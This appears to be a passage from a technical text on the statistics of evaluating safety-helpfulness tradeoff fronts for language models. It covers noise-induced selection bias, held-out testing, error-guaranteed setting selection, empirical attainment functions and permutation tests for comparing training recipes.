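Testing every setting on the same prompts also helps, because much of the prompt noise then cancels. If the errors at any two settings have correlation r, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). With r = 0.75, the best of 20 settings scores 2.6 points too high instead of 5.3.

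### Noise can draw a tradeoff curve

Suppose that 20 settings all truly score (80, 80), with independent errors on the two axes. The true front is a single point, but the measured front usually has several. If the settings are ranked from highest to lowest measured safety, the kth setting is on the measured front only if it has the highest measured helpfulness of the first k, which has probability 1/k. The average number of points on the measured front is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6.

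Of any two undominated points, one scores higher on safety and the other on helpfulness, so together the points look like a tradeoff curve. On average, the highest safety score on the curve is 85.3% and the highest helpfulness score is also 85.3%, although no setting is actually better than any other.

Testing more settings also makes it easier to meet a target by luck. With 200 prompts per axis, a setting whose true rates are 80% on both axes has about a 2.7% chance of scoring at least 83% on both. The chance that at least one such setting does so is about 13% with 5 settings and 43% with 20.

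The bias is small when neighbouring settings differ by much more than the noise, because noise then rarely changes which settings are on the front. A finer sweep adds nearly equal settings, which noise can reorder.

Noise can also remove good settings from the front. If one setting has true scores of (80, 80) and another has (79, 79), the worse setting appears on the front about 61% of the time. About 18% of the time, it removes the better one from the front. A bootstrap can show how unstable a setting's place on the front is, but it can't remove the noise already in the data.

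### The user can pick the wrong setting

Branke (2023) argues in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* that counting wrongly included and wrongly excluded settings is not enough. Even if the front contains the right settings, the user still has to choose one using the measured scores, and may choose badly.

Suppose two settings have true (safety, helpfulness) scores of (90, 60) and (80, 75), but their measured scores are (92, 63) and (79, 73). A user who values both axes equally compares the sums. The measured sums are 155 and 152, so the user picks the first setting and loses 5 points, because the true sums are 150 and 155. A user who gives safety three times as much weight would pick the first setting with or without the noise, and loses nothing. The harm from noise therefore depends on the user's preferences.

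Branke builds this into the R2 score, which averages over many weightings of the objectives. For each weighting, the corrected version picks the setting with the best measured value but scores it by its true value. In a test where lower scores were better, Branke increased the noise twentyfold. Ordinary R2, calculated from the measured scores, improved from 12.7 to 7.1, so the added noise made the results look better. The corrected version worsened from 13.0 to 13.4.

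Many papers calculate their scores from true values alone, which doesn't reward noise but gives a method no credit for reporting its settings accurately. Branke's version gives that credit, but it requires true scores and a distribution of user preferences. For a language model, a large separate test could stand in for the true scores, but someone still has to decide whose preferences to include.

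### Optimistic and pessimistic fronts

Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, propose choosing settings on one set of data and measuring them on another. For a safety-helpfulness front, the procedure would be:

1. Measure every setting on validation prompts and keep the undominated ones.
2. Measure the chosen settings again on separate test prompts.
3. Form the *optimistic front* from the chosen settings that no other chosen setting dominates on the test prompts.
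4. Form the *pessimistic front* from the chosen settings that dominate no other chosen setting on the test prompts.

Suppose three chosen settings have validation scores for (safety, helpfulness) of (90, 60), (80, 75) and (70, 85), and test scores of (88, 61), (82, 74) and (73, 73). On the test set, the second setting dominates the third. The optimistic front is {(88, 61), (82, 74)} and the pessimistic front is {(88, 61), (73, 73)}. A user who picked the third setting for its 85% helpfulness gets 73% on the test set.

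Reporting the optimistic front alone would hide this. Feurer and colleagues point out that users choose before they see test results, so they may pick a setting that the optimistic front leaves out. A method could also return a huge number of settings, and the optimistic front would keep only those that did best on the test data.

Feurer and colleagues conclude that method A beats method B if A's pessimistic front dominates B's optimistic front. They also make a weaker comparison by checking whether A's pessimistic front has a higher hypervolume than B's optimistic front.

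They tried the protocol on two methods for classifying credit applicants, with precision and recall as the two axes. These are the hypervolumes for one of the methods, a linear model:

| Configurations tried | Validation | Optimistic, test | Pessimistic, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.597 |
| 100 | 0.594 | 0.580 | 0.563 |
| 200 | 0.633 | 0.599 | 0.586 |
| 500 | 0.634 | 0.592 | 0.564 |

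Ten times as much searching raised the validation hypervolume by 9%, but both test values fell. Anyone comparing only the validation fronts would have seen an improvement that did not carry over to new data.

After 200 configurations, the random forest's pessimistic hypervolume was 0.606, higher than the linear model's optimistic hypervolume of 0.599. But the linear model had some configurations that the random forest's front did not dominate, so neither front dominated the other.

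The protocol has no known error rate, because the test scores are noisy too. If four equally good settings are each tested on 200 new prompts, the highest score will still be 2.9 points too high on average. A small gap between the two fronts doesn't prove accuracy either, because a method that returns only one setting has no gap at all, however noisy the test is.

### Selected safety instructions on new prompts

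In *The Safety Operator* (2026), Dherin, Munn and colleagues show how well selected settings hold up. They optimised the safety instruction in the system prompt of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. A weight controlled how strongly the optimisation discouraged the instruction from affecting harmless requests. They tried 16 values for this weight and saved many versions of the instruction during optimisation.

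They first tested each version on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with one answer per prompt. They kept the versions that seemed to reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal compared with the original instruction. They then tested these on 200 new prompts, with five answers per prompt and five judgements of each answer.

| What the optimisation changed | Looked better on both axes | Still better on new prompts |
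|---|---|---|
| The instruction's internal representation | 11 | 10 |
| An added suffix of arbitrary text | 11 | 10 |
| An added suffix of fairly readable text | 65 | 31 |
| The instruction, using an earlier method | 137 | 88 |

Of the 65 readable suffixes from 747 saved versions, 48% looked better than the original on both axes in the second test. A version no better than the original would still have roughly a 25% chance of doing so, if the errors on the two axes are independent. The higher rate suggests a mixture of real gains and luck, but the versions are not independent evidence. In the first row, for example, five of the ten successes came from the last 25 steps of a single optimisation.

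"Still better" also refers only to the point estimates. Of the 51 successes in the first three rows, just two had 95% intervals that excluded zero on both axes. The stronger one reduced harmful compliance by 3.9 points and over-refusal by 4.0. These reductions probably overstate the true gain because they are the best of many test results. Their intervals account only for variation between repeated answers to the same prompts.

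The results were worse when Dherin and colleagues started from a longer safety instruction. On the first set of prompts, 18 arbitrary suffixes had looked at least as safe as the original instruction and less prone to over-refusal. On new prompts, 15 of them were less safe than the original, by up to 4 points. All 18 still reduced over-refusal, so most had traded safety for less over-refusal instead of improving the tradeoff. Only about 1.2% of harmful requests in the first set had succeeded with the original instruction, so one or two answers could decide whether a suffix looked at least as safe.

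New prompts from the same source also can't show whether a gain will carry over to other kinds of prompt. On XSTest, all 11 versions from the first row refused harmless prompts at least 5.6 points more often than the original instruction did.

### Choosing settings with an error guarantee

An evaluator can also use the data to decide which settings meet a fixed goal, while limiting the chance of accepting any that don't. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, describe this approach, called *learn-then-test*. It works as follows:

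1. Set a limit on the true failure rate, such as 5% harmful compliance, and an error level, such as 5%.
2. For each setting, calculate a *p-value*, which bounds the probability of a result at least this good if the setting's true failure rate were above the limit.
3. With K settings, accept those whose p-value is at most the error level divided by K. This is the *Bonferroni correction*.

With these numbers, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted setting meets the limit. The user can then pick any of them without weakening this guarantee. If the user picks the one that looks most helpful, its helpfulness score will still tend to be too high.

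The correction makes the test stricter. Suppose each setting answers 1,000 harmful prompts. An exact binomial test of one setting would accept up to 38 harmful answers, but with 20 settings the maximum falls to 31. The choice of p-value matters too. A simpler formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, gives

p = exp(−2n(limit − measured rate)²)

when the measured rate is below the limit. With n = 1,000 prompts and no harmful answers at all, this is exp(−5) ≈ 0.0067. That is above the required 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so the formula could never accept any of the 20 settings.

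*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing the error level. The evaluator ranks the settings from most to least promising, tests each in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. A false acceptance can occur only if the first unsafe setting on the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Each setting can therefore have up to 38 harmful answers and still pass. However, the order must not depend on the data used for the tests. An unsafe setting near the top can also prevent good ones below it from being tested.

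*Pareto testing* uses one part of the data to estimate the front and rank its settings, and the other part to test them in that order. If a goal sets minimum levels for both safety and helpfulness, each setting's p-value is the larger of its p-values on the two axes. Both axes need testing. In a wireless network example with limits on two delays, Farzaneh and Simeone found that controlling only one delay left the other above its limit in 83% or 87% of trials, depending on which one they controlled.

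These procedures guarantee that accepted settings meet a goal, but not that those settings belong to the true front or that one method beats another. If method A has an accepted setting and method B has none, it may be because B was tested on too few prompts.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest way to avoid selection is to declare one setting for each goal before the test and report its score, whatever it is. This score is correct on average and uses all the data, but a better setting may go untested. Declaring 20 settings in advance doesn't avoid selection if the evaluator then reports only the best ones.

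Giving both methods the same number of settings removes an obvious advantage, but both fronts still look better than they are, and not always by the same amount. Suppose all 20 settings of method A truly score 80%, while method B has one setting at 80% and 19 at 60%. With 200 prompts per setting, A's highest measured score averages 85.3% and B's averages 80.0%, though their best settings are equally good. The number of settings must also include every version the evaluator could have kept, such as all 747 readable suffixes in Dherin and colleagues' work.

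Splitting the data gives a score that is correct on average if the evaluator doesn't select again on the test prompts, but the score is less precise. With 200 prompts, choosing on half and measuring on the other half raises the standard error from 2.8 to 4.0 points.

Testing on new prompts also can't correct for luck in training. Suppose each of 20 settings requires its own training run, all the settings are truly equal, and variation between runs has a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 models will be about 5.6 points above the recipe's average, and it will score about as well on new prompts because that model really is better. A company that deploys the model keeps this advantage, but a claim about the recipe requires training the chosen setting again with new seeds.

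*Shrinkage* keeps all the data and moves each score towards the average of the settings. The share of each deviation that remains is

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

Shrinking the scores towards their average keeps only a share of each score's distance from it, equal to the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and the noise 2.8, the share is 16/(16 + 8) = 2/3, so a setting that measures 89% when the average is 80% gets an estimate of 86%. If all the settings have the same true score, the share is zero and every estimate equals the average, so choosing the highest scores no longer inflates the result. On a tradeoff curve the settings differ systematically, so the evaluator should shrink the scores towards a fitted curve rather than the average, though a curve with the wrong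 shape introduces new errors.

Shrinkage also leaves uncertainty about which settings belong on the front. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, studied algorithms that use earlier results to decide which setting to test next. An algorithm that treated the measured front as exact wasted tests on points that had scored well by chance, and the-front it found had its points bunched together. Replacing the measured scores with a statistical model's best estimates, which works much like shrinkage, still gave bunched fronts. The points were well spread when the algorithm instead averaged over many plausible fronts.

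## The attainment function

Repeating a recipe ten times gives ten fronts, which differ because training, prompts, sampled answers and judges all vary. The *attainment function* summarizes these fronts by giving the probability that a run attains any given goal. For example, a developer who needs 75% safety and 70% helpfulness can read off how often the recipe achieves both at a single setting. Fonseca and Fleming proposed the idea in 1996, and Grunert da Fonseca and colleagues formally defined it in 2001.

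### Definition

For a goal z = (s, h), the attainment function is

α(z) = P(some point of the run's front has safety ≥ s and helpfulness ≥ h)

Nobody knows α exactly, but n independent runs give an estimate, the *empirical attainment function* (EAF):

αₙ(z) = (number of runs that attain z) / n

Neither function can rise as a goal becomes stricter. At any one goal, the EAF is an ordinary proportion with a standard error of √(α(1 − α)/n). For a goal that the recipe attains half the time, the standard error with ten runs is 16 percentage points. With three runs, the estimate for such a goal has a one in four chance of being 0% or 100%. An evaluator who has only one finished model can resample the prompts instead, but the result describes only that model.

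If every run yields a single point, α(z) is the probability that its safety is at least s and its helpfulness at least h. This is the cumulative distribution function of the two scores with the inequalities reversed, because higher scores are better. The earlier formula for the chance that a run meets both minimum levels gives the value of such a function at one goal. With only one axis, α gives the share of runs that reach each score, and the median is the highest score that half of them reach. The attainment function extends this to runs that yield whole fronts.

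### Three runs worked by hand

Suppose three runs of a recipe give these fronts:

- first run: {(85, 60), (70, 80)}
- second run: {(80, 70)}
- third run: {(90, 55), (75, 78)}

The table shows which point of each run, if any, attains four goals.

| Goal | First run | Second run | Third run | EAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 70) | (70, 80) | (80, 70) | (75, 78) | 3/3 |
| (75, 70) | none | (80, 70) | (75, 78) | 2/3 |
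| (80, 60) | (85, 60) | (80, 70) | none | 2/3 |
| (85, 60) | (85, 60) | none | none | 1/3 |

The first run misses (75, 70) because neither of its settings meets both levels.

Checking goals one at a time would take forever, but the EAF changes only along a few staircases. Each staircase, or *level line*, is the edge of the region of goals that at least a certain number of runs attain. To find the corners of the line for two runs out of three:

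1. Take every pair of points from two different runs. Here there are eight pairs.
2. For each pair, write down the lower safety score and the lower helpfulness score. Both runs attain that goal. For example, (85, 60) and (90, 55) give (85, 55).
3. Remove the dominated results. Four of the eight remain.

The line for all three runs is built the same way from triples, and the line for at least one run is the front of all the points together.

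| Runs that attain the goals | Corners of the level line | Area above (50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | (90, 55), (85, 60), (80, 70), (75, 78), (70, 80) | 915 |
| at least 2 | (85, 55), (80, 60), (75, 70), (70, 78) | 735 |
| all 3 | (80, 55), (75, 60), (70, 70) | 475 |

The middle row is the *median front*, the edge of the region that at least half the runs attain. Each of its four corners combines the safety score of one run with the helpfulness score of another, so none of them is a measured point.

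### Reading a median front and its band

*Graphical Tools for the Analysis of Bi-objective Optimization Algorithms* (López-Ibáñez, Stützle and Paquete, 2010) recommends plotting the median line with the best and worst lines. The median suggests where a single run's results are likely to fall, and the width of the band between the best and worst lines shows how much runs vary. A plot of all the points from ten runs is much harder to read, and a plot of one "representative" run depends on who chooses the run.

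The best and worst lines should be read with care because they move as runs are added. If a recipe attains a goal 90% of the time, the goal has a 73% chance of lying inside the worst line after three runs but only a 12% chance after 20. The best line moves outward as runs are added. Pooling the points from all seeds and drawing one front produces this best line, and every single run may fall well short of it. In the example, the best line has a hypervolume of 915, while the best of the three runs has a hypervolume of 775. The lines for 25% and 75% of runs are steadier. Fonseca and Fleming compare a plot of these two lines and the median to a box plot.

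The share of runs that do at least as well as the whole median front can be less than half, because the probabilities apply to each goal separately. Fonseca and Fleming call this the main limitation of their method, and they did not know how to find a similar line for attaining all the goals at once. In the example, two runs attain each corner of the median front, but no run attains all four. The first run misses (75, 70), the second misses (85, 55) and the third misses (80, 60).

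A low EAF value can also have several causes. Grunert da Fonseca and colleagues note that the function combines the quality, spacing and range of the points without separating them. For example, the first run jumps from (70, 80) to (85, 60), and an untested setting in between might have attained (75, 70). Two recipes therefore need equally fine sweeps before we can infer much about training from a difference between their attainment functions.

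### Measured attainment is not true attainment

The EAF counts runs whose measured scores meet a goal. When a run has many settings and few prompts, one of the settings can meet the goal by chance. If all 20 settings of a recipe truly score (80, 80), as in the earlier example with 200 prompts per axis, its attainment function at (83, 83) is still 43%. More runs would only estimate the 43% more precisely. Using more prompts would help, and so would retesting the selected settings on new prompts.

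Testing the chosen settings a second time can also mislead. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026), which searches for prompts that make language models accurate at low cost, points out that attainment surfaces normally use the optimistic front. A narrow band can therefore suggest stable, high quality even when some chosen settings dominate others on the test data. An evaluator can expose the dominated settings by drawing a second band from the pessimistic fronts.

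### Why not average the points?

Averaging, the obvious alternative, works badly for whole fronts. The second run above has one point and the others have two, so there is no natural way to match them. One general method takes every combination of one point from each run and averages the points in each combination. Here that gives four points, of which (85, 61.7), (80, 69.3) and (75, 76) are undominated. No run attains the first, and only one run attains each of the others. The averaged front looks much better than the median front, which has 55%, 60% and 70% helpfulness at the same three safety levels.

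Grunert da Fonseca and colleagues give the general reason. If the curve of best possible compromises bends towards the origin, the average of two points on it lies beyond the curve, which no run can reach. Suppose half the runs of a recipe end at (90, 50), the other half end at (50, 90), and no better result is possible. The average is (70, 70), but no run attains it, so the attainment function there is 0.

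This happens with real models too. The scores of the three seeds that Chang and colleagues compared average to (52.1, 67.4), and none of the three models attains that average. The first falls short on helpfulness and the other two on safety.

Averaging is still right when the variation comes from prompts and sampled answers, because the average at a fixed setting then estimates that setting's true score. Variation between training runs makes the average misleading, because a developer deploys only one of the models.

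Another approach, from *Random Pareto front surfaces* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2024), averages whole fronts. It draws rays up and to the right from a reference point, measures the distance along each ray to every run's staircase, and averages the distances on each ray. The result is always a valid front. On the diagonal ray from (50, 50), the example runs reach (70, 70), (70, 70) and (75, 75), so the mean is about (71.7, 71.7), which only the third run attains. Taking the median distance on each ray instead gives the median front, which is how Fonseca and Fleming first constructed it.

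Another advantage of the median front over any mean is that it depends only on which scores are higher, so stretching an axis moves the front with the data and changes nothing else. The mean front depends on the units and the reference point.

### What the function keeps

Theorem 1 rules out only finite lists of scores for single fronts, whereas the attainment function starts from infinitely many indicators, one per goal. Fonseca, Grunert da Fonseca and Paquete (2005) state this connection in *Exploring the Performance of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimisers with the Second-Order Attainment Function*, and add that scores such as hypervolume discard information before any statistical analysis begins.

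For a single run, the EAF is the list of indicators, so it determines the front completely. For several runs, it is the average of the indicators at each goal. This average omits which goals the same run attained together, but it still shows where on the plot a recipe succeeds and how often.

### Mean hypervolume is a sum over goals

Because hypervolume is an area, we can write it as an integral over the goals above the reference point, counting 1 for each attained goal and 0 for every other:

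H(front) = ∫ 1{front attains z} dz

The mean over runs can move inside the integral, and the mean of a 0-or-1 indicator is a probability:

mean of H = ∫ P(a run attains z) dz = ∫ α(z) dz

Mean hypervolume is therefore the attainment function added up over all goals. In the example, the three runs have hypervolumes of 750, 600 and 775, measured from (50, 50), with a mean of 708.3. The areas in the table of level lines, 915, 735 and 475, have the same mean, as expected.

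*The Relationship Between the Covered Fraction, Completeness and Hypervolume Indicators* (Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca, 2011) proves the result for hypervolumes that give some goals more weight than others. If the weights add up to 1, the mean hypervolume is the probability that a random run attains a goal drawn at random according to those weights. In the example, the mean hypervolume is 708.3 and the square from (50, 50) to (100, 100) has an area of 2,500, so one of the three runs, picked at random, has a 28% chance of attaining a goal picked uniformly from the square. Few developers choose goals uniformly, and one who cares only about safety above 70% could put all the weight there.

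The difference between two recipes' mean hypervolumes is likewise the integral of the difference between their attainment functions, so leads in one area offset deficits in another. Suppose a steady recipe always gives (70, 70), while an erratic one gives (80, 80) half the time and (60, 60) the other half.

| Goals | Area above (50, 50) | Steady recipe | Erratic recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to (60, 60) | 100 | 100% | 100% |
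| beyond that, up to (70, 70) | 300 | 100% | 50% |
| beyond that, up to (80, 80) | 500 | 0% | 50% |

A developer who can do only one training run and needs to reach (70, 70) should choose the steady recipe, which always attains that goal, even though the erratic recipe has the higher mean hypervolume (500 against 400). The two attainment functions cross, although no two individual fronts do, because each front of the erratic recipe either dominates (70, 70) or is dominated by it. A significant difference between mean hypervolumes would not show that the attainment functions cross, no matter how many runs it was based on.

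Mean hypervolume also differs from the hypervolume of averaged points. For a single setting, *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* shows that the mean equals the hypervolume of the average point plus the covariance of the two scores. In Chang and colleagues' three seeds, that covariance is −8.3. The average point has a hypervolume of 210.7 from the reference point (40, 50), but the mean of the three hypervolumes is 202.4, so averaging the points first overstates the recipe's mean hypervolume by 4%.

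With several settings, none of which ever dominates another, the correction adds the covariance between safety and helpfulness at each setting. For each neighbouring pair, it then subtracts the covariance between the safety of the more helpful setting and the helpfulness of the safer one. If each training run shifts every setting by the same amount, all but one of these covariances cancel.

### Goals that runs attain together

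Two recipes can have identical attainment functions and still behave very differently. Take the goals z₁ = (85, 60) and z₂ = (60, 85).

- Half the runs of an all-or-nothing recipe give {(85, 60), (60, 85)}, and the other half give only {(60, 60)}.
- Half the runs of an either-or recipe give {(85, 60)}, and the other half give {(60, 85)}.

Both recipes attain z₁ half the time and z₂ half the time. Both always attain any goal up to (60, 60), and they attain any stricter goal up to (85, 60) or (60, 85) half the time. They also agree at every other goal, so no number of runs would reveal a difference between their EAFs. But each run of the first recipe attains either both z₁ and z₂ or neither, while each run of the second attains exactly one.

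The difference matters to a company that plans to offer both a cautious and a permissive setting of the same model, because the either-or recipe can never supply both. A company that would be content with either setting should prefer the either-or recipe, because half the time the other recipe supplies neither.

The *second-order attainment function* tells the recipes apart. It gives the probability that one run attains both of two goals:

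α₂(z₁, z₂) = P(a run attains z₁ and the same run attains z₂)

It is 50% for the all-or-nothing recipe and 0% for the either-or recipe. If z₁ and z₂ are the same goal, it reduces to the ordinary attainment function. Fonseca and colleagues also subtract the value expected if the two successes were unrelated, which gives a covariance:

cov(z₁, z₂) = α₂(z₁, z₂) − α(z₁)α(z₂)

The covariance lies between −0.25 and 0.25. It is 0.25 for the all-or-nothing recipe and −0.25 for the either-or recipe. In the example with three runs, only the second run attains both (75, 70) and (80, 60), so the estimated covariance is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9.

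The second-order function also determines how much hypervolume varies between runs. Squaring the integral for H gives a double integral over pairs of goals, and taking the mean turns each pair's indicator into α₂. Hence

variance of H = ∫∫ cov(z, z′) dz dz′

With (50, 50) as the reference point, the all-or-nothing recipe has hypervolumes of 600 and 100, and the either-or recipe always has 350. The means are equal, but the standard deviations are 250 and 0. The standard deviation of hypervolume therefore adds information that the first-order function lacks, though it doesn't show which goals are responsible for the variation.

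A second-order function of two scores has four coordinates, so nobody can plot it directly. Fonseca and colleagues fix one goal and draw level lines for the other, or draw brackets between pairs of goals with a strong covariance. They ran a genetic algorithm that forces its solutions to spread out 21 times on a control problem. Pairs of goals that the same run tended to attain together were generally closer to each other than pairs where a run tended to attain only one or the other.

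Attainment functions can also be defined for three or more goals. According to Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca, the function for k goals fully describes the distribution of fronts once k equals the largest number of points a front can have. For a sweep of four steering strengths, k = 4 would be enough. In 2011 they knew of no practical use of the functions for more than two goals, because of the computing involved.

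### The Vorob'ev mean and deviation

The average of random shapes has no single definition, as *Level sets estimation and Vorob'ev expectation of random compact sets* (2010) explains. One option is the *Vorob'ev mean*, the region inside a level line chosen so that the region's area equals the mean area of the random shapes. For fronts, the mean area is the mean hypervolume. With few runs there are few level lines and usually no exact match, so the Vorob'ev mean is the smallest of these regions whose area is at least the mean.

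In the example, the mean hypervolume is 708.3 and the regions have areas of 915, 735 and 475. The smallest region with at least the mean area is the one with area 735, so the Vorob'ev mean and the median front are the same. They differ when a few runs are much better than the rest. Suppose five runs each give one point, three at (60, 60), one at (80, 80) and one at (90, 90). The median front is (60, 60). The mean hypervolume, measured from the reference point (50, 50), is 560, so the Vorob'ev mean is (80, 80), which only two of the five runs attain. The median is the better summary for a reader who wants to know what one run will probably achieve, and it needs no reference point.

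The *Vorob'ev deviation* measures spread as the average area on which a run's attained region and the Vorob'ev mean disagree. In the example, the mean includes an area of 260 where only two of the three runs attain each goal, so a run misses a third of that area on average. Another area of 180 lies outside the mean, where one run attains each goal, so a run attains a third of that area on average. The deviation is 260/3 + 180/3 = 146.7, about a fifth of the mean hypervolume. If all three fronts were the same, it would be 0.

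Tu and colleagues explain that the Vorob'ev mean has the smallest deviation of any region whose area equals the mean hypervolume. The median front doesn't have to meet that condition on area, and its deviation is no larger. Including a goal z adds 1 − α(z) to the deviation and leaving it out adds α(z), so the deviation is smallest when the region includes the goals that at least half the runs attain. This calculation uses only α, so the deviation is the same for the all-or-nothing and either-or recipes.

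### Plotting the difference between two recipes

López-Ibáñez and colleagues compare two recipes by subtracting one EAF from the other. They find every goal at which the EAF of the pooled runs changes, count how many of each recipe's runs attain it, and shade the goal according to the difference. Separate panels show where each recipe has the higher EAF.

In an example from López-Ibáñez and colleagues, two search algorithms each ran 25 times. The second did better at both ends of the front, and the first did very slightly better in the centre. López-Ibáñez and colleagues prefer the second, although most of the fronts were incomparable. That preference is reasonable for someone who might want any part of the curve, but a developer whose acceptable goals all lay in the centre would have no reason to share it.

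They plotted only differences above 20 percentage points, which removes clutter but not noise. With 25 runs of each method and a goal that each method attains half the time, the difference has a standard error of 14 points. A plot covers many goals, so some will pass the 20-point threshold by chance. Deciding whether the largest difference is real requires a hypothesis test that accounts for the number of goals.

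The method also handles only one test problem at a time, and López-Ibáñez and colleagues knew of no way to summarise EAFs across several problems. Evaluators who start from several pretrained models face the same difficulty. The simplest option is to draw a separate plot for each model.

### Computing cost and software

The attainment function is quick to compute for two axes. Fonseca, Guerreiro and colleagues (2011), in *On the Computation of the Empirical Attainment Function*, give an algorithm that sweeps along the sorted points instead of listing all the combinations used in the hand calculation. For n runs with m points in total, its running time grows in proportion to m log m + nm, and no algorithm's running time can grow more slowly. Ten runs of 20 settings each take a few thousand steps.

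A third axis, such as the cost of running the model, raises the computing time to n²m log m, but processing 50 fronts of 240 points each still took only six seconds on one processor core in 2011. With four or more axes, the number of corners alone can grow with the square of m.

Comparing pairs of goals is far slower. In the 2005 work on second-order functions, 10,000 random reassignments of the runs took a single processor of the time 6.5 hours for fronts of roughly 120 to 170 points and 40 days for fronts of about 2,500 points. Fronts from safety-helpfulness sweeps are much smaller.

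The free *moocore* library, by López-Ibáñez, Rooney and Schäpermeier, computes EAFs, hypervolume and epsilon in Python and R. Its version 0.3.2 dates from July 2026. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) presents a smaller package that draws median fronts with bands for two axes. It treats lower values as better unless the user specifies otherwise, so an evaluator can enter harmful compliance and over-refusal rates unchanged but must specify that larger is better for safety and helpfulness scores.

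*HW-GPT-Bench* (Sukthanker, Zela and colleagues, 2024) uses attainment functions in a benchmark of language-model architectures. The benchmark measures how prediction quality trades off against speed and energy use in variants of GPT-2, a small early language model. Energy readings were so noisy that the team took up to 50 for each architecture on graphics processors. Fronts built from the best and the worst readings differed enough that noise could change the outcome of a search.

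## Testing whether two attainment functions differ

Two EAFs based on a few runs each almost always differ somewhere, even if all the runs come from the same recipe. To decide whether a difference is real, Fonseca and colleagues compare the largest gap between the two EAFs with the largest gaps that chance alone produces. Their test extends the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of one score in two groups.

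### The null hypothesis and the largest gap

The null hypothesis is that recipes A and B have the same attainment function:

α_A(z) = α_B(z) for every goal z

The alternative is that the functions differ for at least one goal. The test statistic is the largest gap between the EAFs, in either direction:

D = max over z of |EAF of A at z − EAF of B at z|

D is 1 if every run of one recipe attains the same goal and no run of the other attains it. Finding D only requires checking the corners of the pooled runs' level lines.

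For a single score without ties, published tables show how large D has to be to be statistically significant. No such table exists for fronts, because the gaps that arise by chance depend on how the recipe's fronts vary from run to run. A permutation test instead uses the runs themselves to estimate how large those gaps tend to be.

### The permutation procedure

1. Pool the runs of both recipes, find the corners of their level lines, and record which runs attain each of these goals.
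2. Calculate D for the actual groups.
3. Divide the pooled runs at random into two groups of the original sizes. Each run keeps all its points.
4. Calculate D for the new groups, searching all the goals again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, or go through every possible division if there are few. Fonseca and colleagues used 10,000 random divisions.
6. The p-value is the share of divisions, including the actual one, whose D is at least as large as the actual D.

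If both recipes produce fronts with the same distribution, the labels A and B are arbitrary and every division is equally likely. The chance of a p-value of 5% or less is then at most 5%.

The test has to shuffle whole runs because the points in a run share the same training. Two recipes with three runs each and 20 settings per run give 120 points, and shuffling these separately would treat them as 120 independent results. It would also create fronts that neither recipe could produce, because they would mix points from different models.

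With random divisions, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of divisions drawn and b is the number with a D at least as large as the actual one. The added 1 counts the actual division. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn that many programs report b/m instead, which can be zero and produces too many false positives. The correct formula gives a slightly high p-value if the same division can be drawn twice. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the conditions under which the formula is exact.

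The free program *Attainment Function Tools* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and colleagues, 2011) carries out the test, but it assumes both recipes have the same number of runs.

### An example with three runs each

Let recipe A have the three runs from the earlier example, and let each run of recipe B give a single point:

A: {(85, 60), (70, 80)}, {(80, 70)}, {(90, 55), (75, 78)}

B: {(74, 60)}, {(65, 75)}, {(69, 65)}

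All of A's runs attain (70, 70) and none of B's do, so D is 1. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs to label A. The actual labeling gives D = 1, and so does swapping the two groups' labels.

Two other choices also give D = 1. A's first and third runs and B's second run attain the goal (65, 75), but the other three runs do not. Putting the three runs that attain it in one group therefore separates the groups completely at that goal, whichever group is called A. The p-value is 4/20 = 0.20, even though the recipes did not overlap at all at (70, 70).

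This could not happen with a single score, because only one division puts the three highest runs together. With two axes, the runs rank differently for different goals, so a large gap is more likely to arise by chance. If B's second run had scored (65, 69), only the actual division and its mirror image would have given D = 1, and the p-value would have been 0.10.

### How many runs the test needs

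With n runs of each recipe, there are C(2n, n) ways to divide the pooled runs, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. Swapping the labels never changes D, so at least two divisions match the actual D. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

2 / C(2n, n)

| Runs of each recipe | Divisions | Smallest p-value | Smallest gap that could be significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
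| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | none |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 4/4 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 5/5 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 5/6 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 | 7/10 |
| 21 | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 9/21 |

With three seeds per recipe, this test can never give a significant result at the 5% level, however large the difference is and however many prompts or settings the evaluator uses. A non-significant result from three seeds is therefore no evidence that two recipes are equally good.

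The last column comes from the test for a single score. If we rank the runs only by their highest safety, the largest gap in that ranking cannot exceed D. So if no two runs tie on highest safety, the threshold for D is at least as high as the single-score threshold. With four or five runs in each group, only complete separation at some goal can be significant.

Adding a run to just one recipe also lowers the smallest possible p-value. With three runs of A and four of B, there are 35 divisions. The groups differ in size, so their labels can't be swapped, and the smallest p-value is 1/35 = 0.029, the same as with four runs of each.

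Comparing more recipes requires more runs of each. Fonseca and Grunert da Fonseca, in *The Attainment-Function Approach to Stochastic Multiobjective Optimiser Assessment and Comparison*, say that the method still needs a way to handle multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction is available but strict. Five recipes form ten pairs, so each pair has to reach significance at 0.05/10 = 0.005, which is possible only with six or more runs per recipe.

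### The 2005 experiments

Fonseca and colleagues tried the test on two problems. In the first, two genetic algorithms designed a controller, and only one forced its solutions to spread out. In the second, two local search algorithms looked for short routes through 100 cities, with each route's length measured by two different measures of distance. One algorithm considered every change to a route that the other did, and more.

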